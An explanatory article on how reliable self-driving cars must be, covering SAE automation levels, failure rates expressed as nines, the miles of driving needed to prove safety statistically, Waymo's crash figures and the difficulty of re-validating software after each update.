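# Reliability engineering in self-driving cars and the pressure to release new features

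## How reliable does a self-driving car have to be?

A self-driving car uses sensors, a computer and software to do some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Google began testing such cars in 2009, and people in several American cities can now hire one with nobody in the driver's seat. Reliability engineering is the study of how often a product fails and how to make failures rarer. An occasional failure in most consumer software wastes a little of the user's time, but a failure in a moving car can kill someone. Developers therefore have to divide their engineers' effort between making what a car already does fail less often and adding features that customers and investors can see, such as motorway driving or service in a new city.

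How developers should divide their effort between reliability and new features depends partly on how rarely the car has to fail. The usual standard is the human driver, which is demanding. Americans have millions of crashes a year, but they drive about three trillion miles in that time.

### Driver assistance and driverless systems

The phrase "self-driving" covers two kinds of product that need very different degrees of reliability. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time while a human watches the road. This is driver assistance, and the human remains fully responsible for driving, according to *Levels of Automation*,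 a summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety. SAE's public chart, printed in SAE Update (2022), reads "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", and this applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals.

At Level 4, the system is responsible for driving within a limited service area, and nobody aboard needs to be able to drive. "Driverless" here means that no human in or near the car is ready to take over. The system works within an operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather its developer designed it for. At Level 3, a human may look away but must take over on request, while a Level 5 system has no limits on place or conditions. According to NHTSA, every car on sale in the United States still requires the driver's full attention.

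The ISO/SAE levels describe who has which job, but not how well anyone does it. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under these definitions.

Software that drives without a human has to make far fewer dangerous mistakes than software a human supervises. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. If the person at the wheel catches 998 of every 1,000 such mistakes, the car crashes once in 500,000 miles, which is close to the ordinary American rate. If the person's attention slips and they catch only 990, the car crashes once in 100,000 miles. With nobody at the wheel, the same software crashes once in 1,000 miles. To do without the human and keep the first crash rate, the developer has to make the software's dangerous mistakes 500 times rarer. Removing the driver takes away a safeguard against software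 mistakes, although it also takes the driver out of the chain of events that can lead to a crash, which NHTSA fairly lists as a benefit of higher automation.

### Failure rates and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures of a specified kind per mile driven. The kind has to be specified because the rates differ widely. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives figures for American drivers in 2013 of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock write F for the failure rate per mile and R = 1 − F for reliability, the chance of driving any given mile without a failure. For deaths, the 2013 figure gives a reliability of 99.9999989% per mile.

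Engineers shorten such figures by counting the nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. The number of nines is −log₁₀(F), where F is the failure rate, and it doesn't have to be a whole number. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla, calls the progress from each nine to the next the "march of nines".

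A car that needs help on 1% of its ten-mile trips fails once every 1,000 miles. At the 2013 rates, human drivers had a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, and someone died about every 92 million miles. The interval between reported crashes is therefore about 526 times as long as the car's interval between failures, a gap of 2.7 nines. The interval between deaths is about 92,000 times as long, a gap of almost exactly five nines.

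The table gives the same events in three units. The last column assumes 100 driving decisions per mile.

| Event | Miles per event | Nines per ten-mile trip | Nines per mile | Nines per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example car needs help | 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Reported crash, human drivers | 526,000 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Reported injury, human drivers | 1.3 million | 5.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
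| Death, human drivers | 92 million | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The example car has five nines of reliability in one unit and two in another, so a count of nines is meaningless without its unit. The gaps between rows are safer to compare because they are the same in every column.

The gap between the first row and the others needs careful interpretation for a different reason, since a request for help is not a crash. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* separates trips on which a person may have to drive to maintain safety from trips on which a person may have to drive only to reach the destination. A trip on which the car stops behind a badly parked lorry and waits for advice is of the second kind. SAE's committee makes a related distinction for remote help. One of its members explained in an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that a car is still Level 4 if it receives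 instructions and carries out the manoeuvre itself, but not if someone steers it remotely.

Test drivers' interventions raise the same problem. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers study each one afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed had the driver done nothing. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's test drivers had prevented its cars from causing an accident 13 times. If only one in 526 of the example car's requests for help would otherwise have ended in a crash, the car's crash rate would already match the human rate for reported crashes. The count of requests can also miss the car's worst failures, because a car that fails to see a pedestrian does not ask for help.

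Small error probabilities also add up over a journey. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 100 decisions a mile, a ten-mile trip involves 1,000 decisions. A system that gets 99.9% of decisions right would then make at least one error on 63% of trips. At 99.99% the share falls to 9.5%, and it takes 99.999% to reach the 1% of the example. Errors are probably not independent, because low sun or a flooded road can spoil many decisions in a row. Such clustering leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them on fewer trips.

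### Which human drivers?

The national death rate has changed little overall since RAND's study. It rose from 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 in 2025, when an estimated 36,640 people died, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the agency estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). Part of that drop is seasonal, since the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a higher rate of 1.12 for the same six months.

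Crashes are harder to count than deaths because many drivers never report minor ones. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives newer, rounded figures of 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles. That is about 210 per 100 million miles, close to RAND's 190. Kalra and Paddock show that allowing for unreported minor crashes would roughly double the RAND figure, to 382. A driverless fleet that logs every scrape will therefore look worse than it is when compared with the police figures.

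A national average is the wrong standard for a car that drives only in certain places. Kalra and Paddock used national totals because they were considering a car that could drive anywhere, and they note that a more limited system needs a different benchmark. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 the death rate per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, with California at 1.11 and Arizona at 1.50. A system with one death per 100 million miles would therefore be worse than the average driver in Rhode Island and better in the other three states. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists vehicle age and differing definitions of a crash among the further obstacles to comparing crash rates. The proper benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted to the roads and places where the automated system drives.

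The effect of this adjustment varies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than the overall driving population and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern safety equipment, so the stricter comparison made little difference. In a separate comparison, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crash involvements than human drivers matched to the same areas and years. These advantages are large, but a lower rate of claims or crashes does not establish a lower death rate.

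Another question is whether the benchmark should include bad drivers. In 2024, about 30% of road deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% involved speeding, according to National Safety Council data in Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). Someone who drives sober and within the speed limit is safer than the average driver, and might reasonably refuse to hand over to a car that only equals the average. For public safety, the right benchmark depends on whose driving the car replaces. If automated cars replaced every driver, the right comparison would be the average of all drivers, including drunk ones. A robotaxi that mostly replaces taxi drivers, who are seldom drunk at work, has to be safer than that average to save any lives.

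### One failure in ten billion decisions

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance used the death rate to estimate how reliably drivers make each decision. From one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions a mile, she calculated one fatal failure in ten billion decisions. That is a reliability of ten nines, or 99.99999999% (the essay prints one nine too many). She compared this with about 99.9% for the best programs for reading handwritten digits and 99.997% for a text-generation system, and concluded that human drivers are around five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep-learning model.

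Her estimate counts only fatal errors. Counting reported crashes instead of deaths, the same method gives one failure in about 53 million decisions, or one in about 26 million if unreported crashes are included. Either figure removes more than two of the ten nines. Even a crash usually happens because something went wrong earlier and nobody corrected it in time. One reader of the essay objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since a later decision can easily correct most of the wrong ones. A fallible driver who errs once in 10,000 decisions, or every 100 miles, and whose errors are fatal one time in a million would also have one fatal failure in ten billion decisions.

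The figure of 100 decisions a mile is also an assumption. It means a decision every 0.6 seconds at 60 miles an hour, which is plausible but unmeasured. With ten decisions a mile the answer becomes one in a billion, and with a thousand it becomes one in a hundred billion, although the number of people killed stays the same. Vance calls her numbers rough and mentions several other doubts, such as whether to count drunk drivers. Excluding all deaths that involve an impaired driver, while leaving the miles unchanged, improves the human rate by only about 0.15 of a nine.

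The comparison with deep-learning models is weaker than the estimate itself. A digit-reading program gets one look at each image and every misreading counts as an error, whereas a driver, human or automated, can look again a moment later or slow down when something ahead makes no sense. Engineers have also designed roads and vehicles so that a mistake is less likely to kill someone. A developer therefore doesn't need software that makes only one error in ten billion decisions, because it can also lower the death rate by building a car that notices its errors and recovers from them.

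Vance's broader argument holds despite these objections. Researchers mostly judge machine-learning systems by average performance, but a driverless car has to match people in the rare cases where things go badly wrong. The standard test for recognizing handwritten digits has 10,000 images, too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a million. The corresponding test for a driverless car is to drive it, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take at least hundreds of millions of miles to show that its death rate matches that of human drivers.

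## How much driving does it take to prove that a system is safe?

The figure of hundreds of millions of miles assumes that the cars kill nobody during the test. For a fleet that does have fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would take billions of miles. Waymo has now driven far enough to show that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, but not far enough to show the same for deaths.

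### Three calculations

The simplest test is a long run without a death. A car with a reliability of R per mile has probability Rⁿ of driving n miles without a fatal failure. A car no safer than a human driver could have such a run by luck, so the run has to be long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Kalra and Paddock define the confidence level as C = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for the distance gives:

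n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 2013. That distance is ln(0.05), about −3.0, divided by ln(R), about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, where R is the probability of driving a mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. When failures are rare, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is always close to three divided by the failure rate per mile. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles.

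The required distance also depends on how much confidence the tester wants. Car makers sometimes accept 50% for a component, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. Deaths during the test also increase the distance. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, a fleet needs about 435 million miles if there is one death and 578 million if there are two.

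A run without deaths shows only that the death rate is below some ceiling. To estimate the rate itself, a tester has to wait for deaths and count them. A count of x deaths varies randomly by about √x, so the estimate becomes more precise as deaths accumulate. Getting within a fraction δ of the true rate, with 95% confidence, takes this many deaths:

x = (1.96 / δ)²

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. At one death per 92 million miles, a fleet of a hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

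The third calculation is for a developer who wants to prove that its car is better than a human driver. If H is the human death rate and F is the car's lower rate, the distance is:

n = F × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − F))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring the car better when it isn't to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power). If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, n is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the hundred cars. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but a test of that length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car is only 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles.

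| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Failure rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

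Large improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. A car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive only about 580 million miles to demonstrate the improvement. This figure comes from an exact version of the test, because the third formula uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are very few deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release cannot by itself prove that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. They suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step. The hundred cars in their example would cover about 22 million miles a year. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, so its commercial fleet now covers about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in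 less than a year and a half but would need more than half a century to drive 11 billion.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crash counts online. Its cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

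The table below gives the approximate crash counts behind these percentages, estimated from Waymo's published reductions. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from the exact Poisson method Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo cars | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
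|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large, but the figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles but only two in Atlanta. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes in Atlanta.

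For the comparison, Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

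The result can also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. The RAND figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if compared with it.

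### Sorting the federal crash reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using the same federal reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Companies initially had to report almost any physical contact. The data also include updates to reports, as well as duplicates, because two companies may each have to report the same crash.

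In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 records, dated July 2021 to December 2024, to 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. That left 736 with a usable description. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 (22%), of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

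Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
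| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it is based on only two crashes. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the cars could be far safer than human drivers or far more dangerous. Later data on Waymo's website, covering many more miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

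The 68% reduction depends heavily on how the authors sorted the reports. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would give Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate. The authors set aside 308 of the 372 as not reportable. Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate if they had set aside 139 of those, nearly half, by mistake. That seems unlikely, because federal records mentioned police involvement in 68% of all the incidents they marked as reportable and in 16% of the rest. If 16% of the 308 also belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

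Other researchers using the federal file have to avoid several further mistakes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which used a language model to classify the reports, points out that Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A search for only "None" therefore finds almost no crashes except Waymo's. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies tow any automated car that can't resume driving by itself. The file contains 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, which should reduce the number of trivial incidents in the file.

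California's disengagement reports, in which companies recorded how often their test cars stopped driving themselves, are even less suitable for comparing companies. Each company chose its own routes and test conditions, so a low count may simply reflect easy roads (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*).

### Can 271 million miles say anything about deaths?

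At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died in 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the data would have shown only that the death rate was no higher than 1.10, at 95% confidence. That is just above the national rate, so Waymo would have fallen slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's easiest test.

The national rate, however, counts people killed, while Waymo's data count Waymo cars involved in crashes. A study by Teoh and colleagues allows a closer comparison. Human drivers in the study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

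Federal reports show no fatal crash involving a Level 4 car from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence by itself, because human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles and would have had a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes for the later miles. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse, which held about three crashes by June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. At most three of the crashes Waymo has classified can therefore have been fatal, though it leaves a crash unclassified until it obtains the police report.

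Waymo would count any fatal crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of who caused the crash or which vehicle the victim was in. If a speeding driver ran into a queue at a red light and killed someone, a Waymo car struck in that queue would count as one fatal involvement. Police data count human drivers the same way, so the comparison remains fair, but such a crash provides little evidence of how well the software drives.

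The next table shows what we could conclude from each possible count. The upper limit is the highest rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.75 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.32 | No, narrowly |
| 3 | 2.86 | No |

One or two crashes would change the conclusion, so Waymo's caution about deaths is justified. The human rate in the table is also uncertain because it covers whole urban areas, including fast roads where Waymo's cars may seldom have driven. The human rate on the streets Waymo uses may be lower, which would make it harder to beat. If Waymo's cars really do have 80% fewer deaths than the 2013 national rate, showing it would take 580 million miles, which the fleet should reach around the end of 2027.

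Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo's cars are in few serious crashes, and replacing human drivers with software removes the risk of drunk driving. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulator. They also test the software only in crashes that human mistakes caused, and the software may make different mistakes.

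### Disputes over the human benchmark

The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.28. Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for the injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at about 32% of the total. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 makes the same correction.

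| Injury crashes per million miles | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, IIHS, corrected | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

After the correction, the two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city during their study. Waymo gives more weight to dense districts, where crashes are more frequent. The IIHS figure is therefore probably too low for the streets Waymo serves, but an adjustment as large as Waymo's deserves an independent check.

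Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers however this dispute is settled. Applying the corrected IIHS rates to Waymo's mileage in these four cities gives about 68% fewer injury crashes, compared with the 82% that Waymo reports for all five. Without any allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction is about 54%. These figures are rough because the human rates cover 2021 to 2024 and most of Waymo's miles are more recent.

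The correction for unreported crashes is open to dispute because it relies on a national estimate, which may be wrong for a particular city. If Waymo kept its own benchmark but dropped the correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, and the number of people it says avoided injury would fall from at least 841 to about 513. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Some of these crashes involving human drivers probably go unreported too, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage in these categories.

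Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars in reportable driverless crashes were empty. About 81% of the crashes with an empty car caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers aboard. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers crashes above a minimum severity involving driverless cars from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes.

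Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by 82%, as injury crashes have. This is a good reply, because if empty cars explained most of the improvement, airbag crashes would have fallen much less. Empty cars do inflate the injury figure somewhat. If they had caused injuries as often as Waymo's occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 75%.

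Empty cars still add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a large enough increase could cancel the benefit. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% for this to happen, but that figure understates its own case. If robotaxis have 80% fewer crashes per mile, they would have to drive five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before crashes returned to their old level.

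### Which roads and which crashes?

Both comparisons cover ordinary streets only. Waymo has driven too few motorway miles for a separate result, and it also leaves motorways out of the human benchmark. This makes the comparison fair but leaves the safety of Waymo's motorway driving unproven. According to Teoh and colleagues, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on motorways. Quartz (2026) reported a similar objection from analysts, who pointed out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. The five cities also get little snow.

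Even on ordinary streets, Waymo's cars and human drivers don't drive in quite the same conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe, and weighting the benchmark by district doesn't fully correct for this. The time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Neither analysis could adjust for this, because official mileage figures don't separate day from night.

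A car might also be far safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous in one uncommon situation, such as when children are leaving school. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash partly addresses this concern. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had an expected 93, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. The advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, where another driver is likely to be responsible. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

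Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to break down by age or place, so the statistics cannot rule out that the software performs worse near schools. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Investigators can learn from a single crash whether the software has a fault that would recur. The overall average also pools years of driving by many versions of the software, so it describes the current version only approximately.

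Crash figures omit some harm. Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo counts a crash only if its own car hit something or was hit, which includes being hit after stopping unexpectedly. The data leave out cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or makes another driver swerve into a third car. The human benchmark omits such events too, but nobody knows whether robotaxis and human drivers cause them equally often.

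### Who checks the figures, and what about other companies?

Waymo collects the mileage, files the crash reports and chooses which results to present first. In June 2025 it redesigned its website to focus on the most severe crashes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), though it still offers figures on minor collisions for download. The underlying problem, as Lin and colleagues describe it, is that the company with the best data on its cars also has an interest in the outcome.

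Several safeguards reduce this concern. Waymo publishes the identification number of each federal report it uses, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. It has published its methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals, and NHTSA can take action against a company that fails to report. Injuries can also be checked against insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. The insurance study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* also found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. But the insurer Swiss Re did that study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

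The IIHS study is more independent, but it still used Waymo's mileage figures and written crash descriptions. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold to account for the result, which is hard to believe. The descriptions are a more realistic worry. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* tested whether a language model could tell from companies' crash descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. Damage locations in the federal file showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues also used the descriptions to judge which car struck the other, so their finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than human drivers could be too favourable.

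*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem for rear-end crashes by using damage locations to compare how often automated cars strike the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle strikes them from behind. Human drivers as a group have a ratio of exactly one, since every such crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. Driverless cars had a ratio of 0.12, striking another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. The calculation needs no mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, but the 95% interval runs from zero to 0.45 because the other companies had so few crashes.

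A company's cars could rarely strike other vehicles and still be in many crashes, so a low ratio doesn't show that they crash less often overall. Teoh and colleagues could compare overall crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but the researchers could not calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage. Electrek puts Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison would have had only one or two police-reported crashes over that distance.

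## What happens to the evidence when the software changes?

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many releases of its software. The formulas in the previous section treat such miles as trials of one system with a constant chance of failure per mile. But each release may have a different failure rate, and the one now on the road could be better or worse than the average.

An engineer can often trace which other parts of a conventional program a changed line could affect. Much of a modern self-driving system consists of neural networks, which learn from examples, and nobody can trace their behaviour in the same way. To correct a network's mistake, developers typically add examples of the situation and train it again. Retraining adjusts numerical parameters that the network also uses in other situations, so a network that has become better at roadworks may respond a little differently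 to cyclists. Engineers call it a regression when a new release does something worse than an earlier one did. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might only push its failure rate up and down, with no lasting improvement.

### Software too reliable to test

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft before cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure, and one running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

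They also asked whether developers could predict reliability from a trend instead of measuring it. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair it and test it again, and failures become rarer. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Each repair also creates a new program, whose reliability the developer has predicted from the trend but never measured.

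Driving is a slightly easier case. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, American driving causes about one death every three million hours, and a car with a fifth of the human death rate would cause about one every 15 million. A robotaxi company can also run thousands of cars at once, while the makers of expensive aircraft systems can seldom test more than ten copies. The company can therefore test a car to this standard, but only if the car's software stays the same for long enough.

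Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related argument in the same year. As Bishop and colleagues summarise it, a requirement can be so strict that a system could fall short of it and still pass any test its maker could practically run. Confidence that the system will work over far more miles than anyone has observed must then come mostly from other evidence. For example, suppose a tester treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before testing, then sees T miles without a failure. The chance of another t miles without one is T / (T + t). After 100 million miles without a failure, the chance of another 100 million is one half, and the chance of another billion is one in eleven.

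In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, wanted automated cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They estimated that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving, which Waymo's present fleet would need 150 years to complete. They added that if a single line of the planning software changed, the test would have to start again, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a new failure.

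Mobileye had a reason to emphasise the problem, since it was proposing an alternative to testing by mileage. Its engineers had written mathematical rules for careful driving and wanted to prove that a car follows them. Being 1,000 times safer than human drivers is also a much stricter target than matching them. But even the easiest of Kalra and Paddock's tests would take Waymo's fleet more than a year, too long to finish between frequent updates.

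### Would crash figures reveal a worse release?

Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, so they drive about 23 million miles on a release that stays in use for six weeks. The table shows what would happen if a new release doubled the rate of each type of crash, calculated from Waymo's crash counts. The alarm level is the smallest count that would have less than a 5% chance of being reached or exceeded if the rate had stayed the same.

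| Type of crash | Expected at the old rate | Expected at double the rate | Alarm level | Chance of reaching it after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 7 | 14 | 12 | 71% |
| Any reported injury | 16 | 31 | 23 | 94% |

Waymo would usually miss a doubling in the rate of serious crashes. Even at the doubled rate, the release would have a 60% chance of no serious crash in its six weeks. A single crash would be weak evidence of a doubling, because the old release had a 22% chance of at least one over the same distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, Waymo would need to drive about 800 million miles with one release, which would take four years at the present pace.

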